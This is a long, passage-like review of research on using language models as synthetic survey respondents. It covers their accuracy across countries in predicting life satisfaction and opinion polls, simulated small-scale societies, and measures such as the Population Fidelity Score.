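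The evidence is less favourable for predicting individuals' answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four LLMs with a simple lookup that predicts a person's answer from their demographic group. On WVS questions, the LLMs' accuracy was 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points lower than the lookup's. On the General Social Survey, which covers only the United States, the best LLM matched the lookup. The lookup used real answers from both surveys, so this advantage alone does not easily explain why the LLMs trailed it by so much more on the international WVS.

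### Countries that look too similar

Average life satisfaction differs between countries partly because some have more people who are poor, ill or out of work. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used regression to remove the influence of such characteristics. The country effect is the remaining difference in satisfaction between people in one country and otherwise similar people in the United States. It may reflect culture, language or institutions.

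In people's real answers, the country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0. In the LLMs' predictions, most were between −0.5 and +0.5, and Llama's were within about 0.2 of zero. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians reported being much more satisfied than similar Americans, but the models predicted effects near zero or negative for these countries. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest real effects, but the models predicted satisfaction only modestly below average there. A researcher who relied on the predictions would miss most of Latin America's well-documented advantage in happiness and most of the dissatisfaction in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

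Some flattening is unavoidable when a model makes a single best guess for each person. Two people with identical profiles may give answers of 4 and 9, but the model will give both the same score. For this reason, regressions also produce scores that vary less than real ones, as Powdthavee (2026) found in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*. Satellite estimates of poverty similarly fall too close to the average. The flattened country effects need another explanation. If Mexicans are more satisfied than similar Americans, the best guess for a Mexican is higher, and a model that had learned this would reproduce the whole difference.

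Iraq is a poor example of the problem because its survey data look faulty. Powdthavee found that many Iraqi respondents had nearly identical scores for income and life satisfaction, both measured on ten-point scales. If an error in fieldwork or data entry caused this, Iraq's very low satisfaction score may partly result from that error, and a model that predicted a higher score may have been closer to the truth.

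The country with the largest error also depended on the model. GPT, Llama and Claude were least accurate in Ethiopia. GPT and Llama were most accurate in the Netherlands, and Claude in Malaysia. Gemma was most accurate in Iraq and least accurate in Mexico, which makes sense because its scores were too low everywhere. Its errors would be small where reported satisfaction was low and large where it was high, regardless of what the model had learned about those countries.

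*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* found a similar weakness in simulations of economic preferences. It audited eight LLMs, each of which simulated about 70,000 people from 74 countries. The models reproduced many of the differences by gender, age and cognitive ability, but they matched the real data less well when the researchers compared whole countries. Flattening of differences between countries was less common on the cultural map, where the prompt asks directly for a population's answers, so building up a country from simulated individuals may be part of the problem.

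### Characteristics with the wrong weight

To see how the LLMs arrived at their scores, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression on the real answers and on each model's predictions. They then compared how strongly each characteristic was linked to satisfaction, holding the others constant.

| Characteristic | Link with satisfaction in the survey | Link in the LLMs' predictions |
|---|---|---|
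| Feeling free to choose one's own life | Strong | Too weak |
| Household income | Steep rise from the second to the tenth step | Too shallow |
| Education | Weak or absent | Strong rise in three models, but not in Claude |
| Thinking democracy important | Weaker than the models assume | Too strong |
| Unemployment and poor health | Lower satisfaction | Lower satisfaction, but by too much |

The researchers suspect that the models have learned what people write about a good life. In public debate, people often describe education as a route to success, but in surveys it adds little to satisfaction after accounting for income, health and marriage. This explanation is plausible, though comparing weights cannot confirm it.

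All four LLMs also predicted that satisfaction would rise with income at almost the same rate in more and less developed countries. When the researchers divided the countries at the median of the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines income, education and life expectancy, actual satisfaction rose more steeply with income in the less developed half. The models understated the importance of income in the less developed countries and overstated it in the others.

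Suppose, to take invented numbers, that five steps up the income ladder go with 1.5 more points of satisfaction in a poorer country and 0.7 in a richer one, while a model predicts 1.1 in both. Someone using the model to plan a cash transfer would expect too little from it in the poorer country, where the money would probably matter more. The error is also harder to discover there, because fewer surveys exist to check the prediction against. (The survey itself shows only that richer people are more satisfied, which is weaker evidence about what a transfer would do.)

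Iraq's odd data would make the real gradient look steeper in whichever half included Iraq. But each half has 32 countries, so one country is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

### Development, internet use and error

To find where the models did worst, Pataranutaporn and colleagues then estimated how each LLM's error varied with people's characteristics and averaged the result for each country. This part of the error was smaller in countries with a higher HDI, higher GDP per head and more internet users, and larger in countries with more income inequality. They attribute the pattern to training data, which come mostly from rich and well-connected countries.

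Other studies have found similar correlations. In the climate study, all four LLMs made larger errors in poorer and less connected countries. Depending on the model, GDP per head accounted for 11 to 27 per cent of the variation in error, and internet use for 8 to 24 per cent. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that most of the LLM families it tested simulated people's values more accurately in countries with higher GDP per head, internet use and innovation scores.

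The correlation is therefore fairly well established, but the cause is not. Rich countries tend to have high internet use and high HDI scores, so a study of a few dozen countries can hardly separate the three. A more specific weakness is that the error measure used for life satisfaction depends on who lives in a country. If a model makes larger errors for people in poor health, wherever they live, a country with more of them will have a larger average error, even if the model has learned as much about that country as about any other.

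Life satisfaction may also be harder to predict in poorer countries by any method. In Powdthavee's data, people on the lowest income step differed from one another far more than people in the middle did, and earlier research cited in the paper found that differences in well-being shrink as countries grow richer. The regressions, which were not trained on web text, were also least accurate for dissatisfied people. To allow for this, researchers could divide each LLM's error in a country by the regressions' error in the same country. If the ratio still rose as internet use fell, that would strengthen the case that training data is a cause.

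Analyzing the error that individual characteristics could not explain does not settle the matter. According to the preprint, this error rose sharply in less developed countries for GPT, Gemma and Llama. In the journal article, the corresponding result is that country effects became more negative there, which is a different claim. In both versions, Claude's results showed little or no relationship with development, although it too presumably learned from a web dominated by rich countries.

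In the audit of economic preferences, the models' performance in a country was related to economic development and digital infrastructure, but not to population or the number of internet users. If performance depended mainly on how much text comes from a country, the number of users should matter. But that number is only a rough guide to the quantity of text, since users differ in how much they write and in what language, so the result is mainly evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. A direct test would add text from a badly predicted country to a model's training data and check whether its errors for that country fell.

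### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose as a second cause that LLMs generalize from one thing to another because the wording is similar. They tested this with things that do not exist, because the models could not already have learned how such things relate to life satisfaction.

The researchers had an AI model write fake research papers. One set reported that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with their lives and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The researchers placed five other statements between these two, including ones about hearing messages from mythical beings, befriending creatures that speak in riddles and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. They ordered the statements partly by using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. The papers mentioned only the unicorn and dinosaur statements.

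Each LLM received the papers in its prompt, followed by profiles of real WVS respondents with one of the seven statements added. If the models had applied the findings only to the things the papers described, the five statements in between would have had no effect. Instead, GPT and Gemma predicted steadily lower satisfaction as the statements moved from unicorns to dinosaurs. Llama's predictions fell less steeply and more erratically. Claude's fell slightly, but the difference from a control group without the papers was not statistically significant.

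Two further conditions support this interpretation. When the fake papers said that unicorn voices made people less satisfied and dinosaurs made them more satisfied, the slopes reversed. When the papers were about unrelated inventions, no slope appeared. There were four such sets of statements, and the others featured talking household objects, clothes made of moondust and singing mushrooms.

The experiment shows that some LLMs readily extend a reported finding to similar statements. This is not clearly a fault, because a person who had read that unicorn voices are good for you, and knew nothing else on the subject, might reasonably guess that messages from mythical beings are good for you too. The statements with similar wording also had similar meanings, so the experiment cannot show which similarity the models relied on. Testing statements with nearly the same words but opposite meanings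 would distinguish the two.

The link to the survey results is also indirect. Generalizing by wording could explain why the models gave education too much weight, but the experiment did not test education or compare countries. Claude's results fit the theory poorly, because it hardly generalized from the fake papers yet still flattened the real differences between countries. The researchers note that their prompts were artificial and that nobody has yet shown the same mechanism with realistic policy questions.

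### Supplying the missing facts

If a model lacks information about a region, a researcher can put it in the prompt. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried this with Claude, which had overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. They added one sentence saying that sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average life satisfaction than many other regions. They compared Claude's predictions with and without the sentence for 14 countries, including five in Latin America and five others whose averages Claude had estimated fairly well.

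Without the sentence, Claude predicted that people in the four African countries were about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more so. With it, the predictions for all four countries dropped significantly below those for the United States, and their error fell substantially, but they were still well above the real answers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in the journal abstract that supplying context "partly reduced" the biases.

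The sentence also changed the error in Latin America and the other countries it did not mention, and seems to have changed how Claude weighed individual characteristics. A researcher who corrects a model for Kenya would therefore have to recheck its predictions for Brazil. A more basic limitation is that the added sentence nearly gave Claude the answer, and it could be written only because people in those countries had already answered surveys. It was also the same for all four countries, so it could not help Claude tell Ethiopians from Kenyans.

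The same fact can improve one model's predictions and worsen another's. In the climate study, Powdthavee and Geiger first gave the LLMs only a country's name, then added the share of its people willing to give up 1 per cent of their income.

| Model | Error with country name only (percentage points) | Error with the added survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.56 | 5.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.12 | 5.35 |
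| GPT-4o mini | 8.99 | 13.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.89 |

People everywhere tend to underestimate how many others are willing to contribute. Claude and Llama accounted for this, but GPT and Gemini relied too heavily on the figure they were given. Adding average age, education, GDP or temperature made little difference to the two better models' predictions and tended to make the other two models' predictions worse.

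Researchers can also put such facts into the model itself. In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) fine-tuned a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of 16 countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, India and Brazil. They started from national scores for six traits, including trust, patience and altruism, and kept only the sign of each score (positive or negative). They then trained each version on scenarios with two possible answers, one showing more of a trait than the other, which made the answer that matched the country's sign more likely.

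The fine-tuned models then answered WVS questions that did not name the country. On trust, every model for a country with a positive score ranked above every model for a country with a negative score, and the models' ranking correlated at .74 with the original trust scores. But Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues could not establish that the models' answers agreed with those of WVS respondents in the same countries, and results for the other traits were mixed. Keeping only the signs also introduces a new form of flattening, because models for two countries with the same six signs receive the same training.

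### Results from 2026 models

The four LLMs in the life-satisfaction study are now old. In the closest follow-up, Powdthavee, who co-wrote that study, tested six newer models in September 2026 on 93,901 WVS respondents from 66 countries and territories. The profiles were similar to those in the first study, but this time the models answered on the survey's own scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how much satisfaction varied among people on the same income step, and how much average satisfaction rose with each step.

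| Source | Standard deviation within income steps | Reduction in spread | Rise in satisfaction per income step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 2.17 | | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% | 0.240 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% | 0.284 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% | 0.262 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% | 0.256 |

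Five of the six models still removed more than half of the spread between people. Gemini did much better, but Powdthavee warns against reading too much into differences between models, because their settings differed and each gave only one answer per person. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen ran with their reasoning switched off, so the results may not show their best performance.

The income gradient is now slightly too steep, whereas in the 2025 study it was too shallow. The two results are not directly comparable because the 2025 study held people's other characteristics constant, while the gradient in the table also reflects the better health and greater freedom that tend to come with a higher income. When Powdthavee changed only the income in 2,000 profiles, Claude's predictions rose by 0.154 points per step. The survey's own gradient is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from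 0.176 to 0.263 that includes the gradient of every model except Qwen.

The new models were good at predicting which groups vary most in life satisfaction. In the survey, the spread on the lowest income step was about 45 per cent above the average spread. Claude's predictions had a much smaller average spread, but the spread on the lowest income step was about 58 per cent above that average. All six models also correctly predicted more variation among unemployed people than among employed people, and among people with little education than among graduates. A researcher could use these predictions to decide which groups need a larger survey sample, but not to estimate how many people in those groups are very dissatisfied.

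The models reproduced this pattern less well in individual countries. Powdthavee calculated how quickly the spread shrank with income in each country and compared the survey's ranking of countries with each model's. Excluding Iraq, the correlations ranged from .54 to .80. Powdthavee does not report the models' mean absolute errors or country effects, or compare income gradients between more and less developed countries, so it remains unknown whether newer models still underestimate Mexicans' life satisfaction and overestimate Ethiopians'.

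## Synthetic survey respondents in Chile and Mexico

Replacing an opinion poll is harder than predicting one person's life satisfaction. A poll has to give the right share of people choosing each answer, and its users usually want to know how groups differ, such as whether older Chileans trust the police more than younger ones. Chile and Mexico are useful for testing synthetic respondents because both countries have good surveys to compare them with.

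### How researchers build a silicon sample

Researchers usually start from a real survey and turn each respondent's coded characteristics into sentences, such as "You are a 52-year-old woman in a rural area. You finished secondary school." The LLM answers a survey question as each of these people, and the researchers compare the LLM's totals with those from the real survey.

Researchers can let the model write an answer, or they can read the probability it gives each option before it writes anything. The probabilities show the spread of answers for each profile from a single request, but some commercial models do not supply them in usable form.

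Starting from a representative survey corrects one fault in the training data, which is that internet users are not typical of the population. The estimate for the whole country is

share giving an answer = sum over all profiles of (profile's share of the population × share of that profile giving the answer, according to the model).

Suppose a country is 70 per cent urban and 30 per cent rural, and the model predicts that 40 per cent of urban people and 60 per cent of rural people trust the police. Weighting these predictions by population share gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, or 46 per cent. If the urban prediction is right but 80 per cent of rural people actually trust the police, the true figure is 52 per cent. Using the correct population shares does not fix errors in the model's predictions for each group.

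### From American voters to six countries

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, called silicon sampling, and used OpenAI's GPT-3 to simulate participants in the American National Election Studies. Each profile listed up to ten facts about a real participant, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted.

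| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes matched | Votes matched, independents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 result. However, the profiles made votes much easier to predict. GPT-3 matched 97 per cent of strong partisans' votes, but a rule that strong partisans vote for their own party would probably do about as well. For independents, GPT-3 was not much more accurate than chance. Profiles would be less useful for prediction in a country where few people identify with a party.

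Argyle and colleagues call a model's success at this task algorithmic fidelity and set four conditions for it. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and they should be able to infer the profile from the answer. The answers should also follow naturally from the profile and reproduce the relationships between characteristics, opinions and behaviour found in real data. To test the last condition, the researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of each participant's survey answers from 2016 and asked for a twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers differed from the real data by an average of only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, although positive and negative differences can cancel out when averaged.

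The researchers limited their claim to American politics and asked others to test the method elsewhere. In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) did so with GPT-3.5 Turbo and World Values Survey respondents from six countries. They asked the model whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first, in Japanese, Portuguese or Swedish where appropriate, and simulated each respondent 100 times. They measured agreement between simulated and real answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when answers match only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always match. Kappa was 0.239 for the United States, 0.024 for Japan and 0.006 for South Africa.

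Qu and Wang concluded that the model performed better for Western, English-speaking and richer countries. Their evidence is strongest for Western countries. Across the six countries, kappa correlated at .971 with being Western, .557 with being developed and only .101 with having English as a main language. But Qu and Wang classed only the United States and Sweden as Western, so the .971 correlation shows little more than that the model did much better for those two countries than for the other four. The comparison is also based on only one question.

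Even the American result depended on more than demographics. With only two answer options, kappa was 0.270 when the Americans' profiles included facts such as whether the person had given money to an environmental group. Without those facts, kappa fell to exactly zero, probably because the model then gave everyone the same answer.

### The Chilean test

In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) used a much better benchmark for a single country. The Centro de Estudios Públicos, a Chilean research centre, had interviewed 1,482 people face to face in 127 municipalities in August and September 2024, with a response rate of 61 per cent. González-Bustamante and his colleagues turned each interview into two profiles. One contained only demographic facts, such as region, age, education and occupation, while the other added the person's ideology and interest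 in politics.

They first tried 13 models on a question about the state of Chile's economy, with five possible answers. The models matched the answers of 44 to 55 per cent of respondents. Adding political attitudes did not reliably help, as it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 53 to 55 per cent but lowered GPT-4o's from 49 to 44. The researchers then put 16 questions to four of the models, which produced 189,696 synthetic answers. The table shows some of the best results, with the economy question for comparison. A dash marks a result outside the researchers' list of the 15 best.

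| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political parties | 94% | 94% | 94% | – |
| Trust in Congress | 89% | 89% | 82% | 78% |
| Trust in the government | 81% | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| Trust in television | 82% | 70% | 81% | – |
| State of the country's economy | 44–49% | 53–55% | 53–54% | 53–54% |

González-Bustamante and colleagues describe the performance on trust as excellent, but three different models had exactly the same accuracy on political parties, 0.940. This suggests that the models predicted distrust for everyone. If 94 per cent of Chileans distrust parties, that prediction would be right 94 per cent of the time without distinguishing one Chilean from another.

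The study's figures for precision support this. Precision is the share of a model's uses of an answer that are correct, averaged here in proportion to how common each answer is among real people. For a model that always gives the majority answer, it equals the accuracy squared. For trust in parties, 0.940 × 0.940 is about 0.883, the published precision of all three models. The same holds for both GPT models on Congress. (The original question offered four levels of confidence, so the researchers may have merged them into two for scoring.)

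The models got the direction of Chilean opinion right on these questions, so a researcher could have used their answers to learn whether Chileans trust their parties, but not which Chileans still do. The models did worst on questions about whether democracy is always preferable to authoritarian government and whether the economy would improve over the next year.

The results for subgroups also looked favourable. The researchers compared GPT-4o mini's performance for men and women, urban and rural residents, and four age groups. Only people aged 45 to 59 stood out, with slightly better results than the youngest group. But if a model predicts the majority answer for nearly everyone, its score in a group depends mainly on how common that answer is there, so equal scores do not show that it represents rural Chileans as well as urban ones. The researchers did not compare performance by education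 or social class, where Qu and Wang had found differences among Americans. Empiria Lab and Pular Consulting funded the study, and Pular's staff commented on it.

### Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates

Argentine and British researchers Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) got less favourable results when they asked how many real interviews a silicon sample is worth. In *Synthetic social data*, they put 15 WVS questions to six models, which answered as people in Argentina, China, Britain and the United States. The difference between the model's average and the human average was statistically significant in 94 per cent of the 90 comparisons, though in a large survey even a trivial difference can be significant.

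Their other test is easier to interpret. They drew small random groups of real respondents and checked whether each group's average or the synthetic average was closer to the average of the whole survey.

| Real respondents drawn | Cases in which they beat the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

By this measure, the synthetic data were worth between one and two interviews. Small groups of unusual respondents, such as upper-class people with only primary education, also outperformed the models in most cases.

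Some features of the design may have exaggerated the models' errors. Five of the questions asked about hardship in the respondent's household, such as going without food or medicine, which is hard to predict from age, sex, class, education and country. The researchers also built a persona for each combination of these characteristics and do not report weighting them by how common each combination is, so part of the error may come from an unrealistic mix of personas. They pooled the results from all four countries, so the study does not show whether the models did worse for Argentines than for Americans.

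Shrestha, Krpan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond WEIRD*, did compare countries, using GPT-4 to simulate people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates answering questions on sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the labour force. On average, the synthetic answers were reasonably similar to the human ones in all three countries. Which country GPT-4 represented worse depends on the measure. Correlations between synthetic and human answers tended to be weaker for the two Gulf states, as a WEIRD bias would predict. But the synthetic participants were also too progressive and too financially literate, and this error was smaller for the Gulf states than for the United States.

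### Steady bias or machine bias

Mixed results like these would make sense if models did not consistently favour the same social groups. In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that on each topic a model gave strongly biased answers that varied little, and that the direction of the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. They argue that critics are right to distrust synthetic respondents but probably for the wrong reason, since many expect models to side with dominant social groups.

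The researchers compared models including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and Mixtral with WVS respondents from Mexico, Russia, Germany, Australia and the United States in three waves between 1995 and 2018. The questions covered happiness, left-right political position, religious attendance and trust in other people. They sorted respondents into 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Most of the models' predictions for these groups were mediocre or worse. The predictions were less accurate than a simple regression on demographics and only slightly better than shuffled survey answers.

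The best predictor of a model's error for a group was how far the group's real answers were from the model's average answer. This mattered more than the group's demographic characteristics in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model estimates that about 40 per cent of any group trust most people. It will look accurate for Germans if 42 per cent of them do, and inaccurate for Mexicans if 12 per cent do. If it also estimates that every group is about as happy as Mexicans really are, it will look accurate for Mexicans on that question. In both cases, the accurate estimate would come from giving every group similar answers, rather than from information about Germans or Mexicans.

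Qu and Wang's American results fit this account. Their simulated Americans chose the Democrats 16 percentage points too often but put the environment first 6 points too rarely. A model with a consistent liberal bias should have overstated both.

But machine bias cannot be the whole explanation. If errors were completely random across topics, they would roughly cancel out over a long questionnaire, and the model's answers would be no closer to one country's than to another's. Atari and colleagues found a clear tilt towards WEIRD countries across 262 WVS variables. They studied answers given without a persona, whereas Boelaert and colleagues studied simulated people from only five countries, none in Africa or Asia apart from Russia's Asian part. A model's default answers may be closer to Western opinion on average and still be closest to almost any group's opinion on a single question. The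 average tilt would then be a poor guide to the error on one question about Mexico.

Part of the problem is unrelated to whose text the model learned from. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe (2026)* reports an experiment in which a model had to choose between two answers, with correct shares of 70 and 30 per cent. The model gave the same answer in all 200 attempts when asked for one answer at a time, but gave 70 and 30 when asked to describe the shares in a single reply. Like almost all public chatbots, it had been tuned to follow instructions. Such a model would make any sample, American or Chilean, look too uniform. Asking for shares would avoid this fault, but it would not correct a wrong estimate of the shares in Chile.

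### Measuring population fidelity

An average can look right even when a silicon sample has all these faults. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores samples on three properties, each from 0 to 1. The paper reuses the survey groups and questions from the machine-bias study.

- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real and simulated answers. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is the difference in shares, so 60 per cent against 75 per cent gives 0.15. On longer scales, answers that are further apart count for more.
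- **Adaptability** compares how much groups differ from one another in the simulation and in the survey. The score is 1 if the typical difference is the same size, and 0.5 if it is either half or twice as large.
- **Structure** measures whether the same pairs of groups are similar or different in both. It is a rank correlation between the real and the simulated distances for every pair of groups, with negative values counted as 0.

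The Population Fidelity Score (PFS) is their geometric mean:

PFS = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3).

A model with an accuracy of 0.83, perfect adaptability and a structure score of 0.06 has a PFS of (0.83 × 1 × 0.06)^(1/3), or about 0.37. An ordinary average would be 0.63, because the two good scores would offset the bad one. The researchers chose the geometric mean because they think a silicon sample must have all three properties.

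They illustrate the point with three imaginary groups whose real averages are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. One model gives every group the same answers as the whole population. Another gives the first group the correct answers but swaps those of the second and third. Both models match the overall distribution exactly and have an accuracy of about 0.93, but each has a PFS of 0.

Structure compares the sizes of the distances between groups and ignores their direction, so the PFS can be high even when a model reverses the order of the groups. If a model swapped the first and third groups instead, every distance between groups would keep its size. Structure and adaptability would both be 1, accuracy would be about 0.87 and the PFS about 0.95. This flaw can only make a score too high, so it does not explain the low scores the researchers found.

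The researchers tested 164 combinations of model version, question and method of collecting answers. Median accuracy was 0.83, but the median structure score was 0.06, and structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the combinations. The models also tended to make groups too similar. On religious attendance and trust, some made groups too different, usually without matching the actual pattern of differences.

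Assigning the survey's average answer to every group would be at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 cases. This baseline needs real answers, like the regressions in the life-satisfaction study, but it shows that a method can reach an accuracy of 0.83 without information about how groups differ.

Most of the 164 combinations use fairly small models, and many use versions the researchers fine-tuned themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra, the one recent commercial model in the study, did better than these medians. The table shows the PFS across all five countries, with written answers, for Terra and some of the other models.

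| Model | Happiness | Left–right position | Religious attendance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 0.245 | 0.317 | 0.000 | 0.221 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.373 | 0.270 | 0.726 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.072 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Mexican fine-tuning | 0.000 | 0.410 | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.352 | 0.380 | 0.593 | 0.363 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, Mexican fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.424 | 0.726 | 0.277 |

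Terra's PFS of 0.726 for religious attendance means its structure score was at least 0.38, far above the median. Groups differ more on this question than on the other three, which may give a capable model more of a pattern to reproduce. On political position, however, Terra scored below the much older GPT-3. Newer models are therefore better at some questions, but researchers cannot assume that progress on one question extends to others.

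The scores also allow a small test of WEIRD bias. When da Silva and colleagues recalculated the PFS within each country, the averages were 0.290 for the United States, 0.273 for Germany, 0.270 for Australia, 0.224 for Mexico and 0.219 for Russia. Accuracy and structure scores were both higher for the three rich Western countries than for the other two. About two-thirds of the results behind these averages come from models fine-tuned on German or Mexican answers, so they are only a rough guide to models without fine-tuning. Even so, they suggest a modest and fairly consistent disadvantage for Mexico and Russia, although results were poor for all five countries.

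### Fine-tuning on Mexican answers

Training models on Mexican survey answers is an obvious remedy if they have too little information about Mexicans. Da Silva and colleagues adapted CultureLLM, a method that takes WVS questions, adds paraphrases and pairs each version with a country's typical answer. They built 1,050 such pairs for Mexico and fine-tuned six models on them. None of the four test questions was in the training data.

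On average, the simulated answers' agreement with the Mexican average, which the PFS leaves out, rose by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The PFS within Mexico showed no clear change (−0.010). It rose in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and the margin of error for a single comparison was about 0.11.

Among the components, median adaptability within Mexico fell from 0.616 to 0.421, while structure hardly changed. The training data contained one answer per question for the whole country, so the models learned the same answer for a retired farmer as for a student in Monterrey. Fine-tuning therefore made the average simulated Mexican more realistic but made the simulated respondents too similar to one another. The same method did worse for Germany, where it moved answers away from the national centre, so the method is limited by more than a lack of data about a country.

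In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the full distribution of answers in each country instead of one typical answer. Their method substantially outperformed the alternatives they tried, even for countries, questions and a whole survey absent from the training data. But their best models still struggled, especially with new questions.

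The two findings are compatible, because Cao and colleagues measured how well a model matches a country as a whole, and that match also improved in Mexico. Da Silva and colleagues tried the distribution method on one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, and the method did better than CultureLLM. The median PFS rose from 0.259 to 0.330, but the score improved in only three of eight tests and fell in three others. Two of the three improvements were on trust, a question the training data already included for four of the five countries.

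The researchers also fine-tuned the same small model on answers from 22 subgroups of Americans, hoping it would learn how groups differ. Its PFS fell in six of eight tests. Answers from American subgroups may be the wrong training data for Mexico or Russia. No one in these studies has yet trained a model on the answers of Mexican subgroups and tested it on new questions, which would require the kind of detailed survey that synthetic respondents are meant to replace.

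### Uses that the evidence supports

The best-supported use is preparing for a real survey. Argyle and colleagues suggest using silicon samples to test question wording, choose between measures and plan the analysis. In one of their studies, GPT-3 listed words people might use to describe Democrats and Republicans, at a total cost of $29. Mistakes at this stage do limited damage because real respondents answer the final questionnaire. González-Bustamante and colleagues see a similar role for silicon samples in Chile, in early trials and as a supplement to surveys.

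Synthetic respondents may also be better at ranking options than at estimating exact shares. *Answering the persona, not the person (2026)* describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes an opinion of a product, and software converts the text into a score by comparing it with sample statements. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, the resulting rankings were about 90 per cent as consistent with human rankings as people were with their own earlier answers. That is a strong result, but ranking personal-care products is quite different from predicting how Mexicans view democracy.

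The evidence does not support publishing synthetic results as findings about a population, especially about differences between its groups. Better models have not removed the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling (2026)* tested two ways of simulating an understudied national population with GPT-5.4, and both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

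Researchers also make many choices, including the model, its settings and how much of each person's background to include. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models (2025)* warns that such choices can affect how well a silicon sample matches human data, and therefore a study's conclusions. Researchers who have survey data can pick the version that matches it best. Without such data, they could pick the version with the most convenient result, and readers would have no way to tell. Fixing the choices in advance would help prevent this.

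Argyle and colleagues require researchers to establish a model's fidelity for the topic and population before using it. This is feasible in a country with regular surveys, where a useful check would include groups already known to disagree and a comparison with the majority answer. In a country without regular surveys, researchers would have to interview people first, and those interviews might make the silicon sample redundant, at least for estimating averages. In the study by Ivetta and colleagues, 16 real people were usually enough to produce more accurate averages than the silicon sample.

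## Simulated members of six small-scale societies

Researchers who simulate Chileans can check their results against a national survey, but for the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, the nearest equivalent is a few field experiments. *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, by González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, uses such experiments to test "synthetic cultural agents", which are LLMs instructed to behave like a representative member of one society. The paper covers six small-scale societies, meaning small communities that live mainly by foraging, gardening or herding: the Hadza, the Machiguenga of Peru, the Tsimané of Bolivia, the Aché of Paraguay, the Orma of Kenya, and the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil.

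Such communities are hard to reach, and experiments can disrupt their lives. González Bonorino and colleagues argue that a simulated trial costs little and intrudes on nobody. It could help researchers improve their instructions before they travel, or suggest hypotheses about a people no economist has studied. They present the method as a proof of concept meant to complement fieldwork, not replace human participants. An earlier version had a bolder title, *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025).

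### From web pages to an agent

The first of three steps in building an agent is to gather information about the society, and the researchers tried three ways of doing this. Asking an LLM to rely on its training data was fastest but least reliable. An LLM that ran its own web searches made fewer mistakes, but its profiles were often too short and its sources hard to trace. The researchers preferred to run the search separately from the LLM. Their software searches Google for the society's characteristics, downloads the pages it finds and cuts them into overlapping chunks of 2,000 words. It then selects the ten chunks most relevant to the request, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation.

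An LLM then turned these chunks into a cultural profile covering topics such as kinship, the economy and values. The researchers worked with models that are now old. They compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4o and found Claude's profiles more coherent and detailed, but their appendix lists GPT-4 as the model behind the experiments. They gave the profile to ChatGPT 3.5 and told it to answer as a representative member of the society. They chose this model because it was cheap and fast, and because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus brought no significant gains in reasoning or coherence.

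### The three experiments

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. If the first player offers $3 out of $10 and the second accepts, they get $7 and $3. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the first would offer the smallest possible amount and the second would accept.

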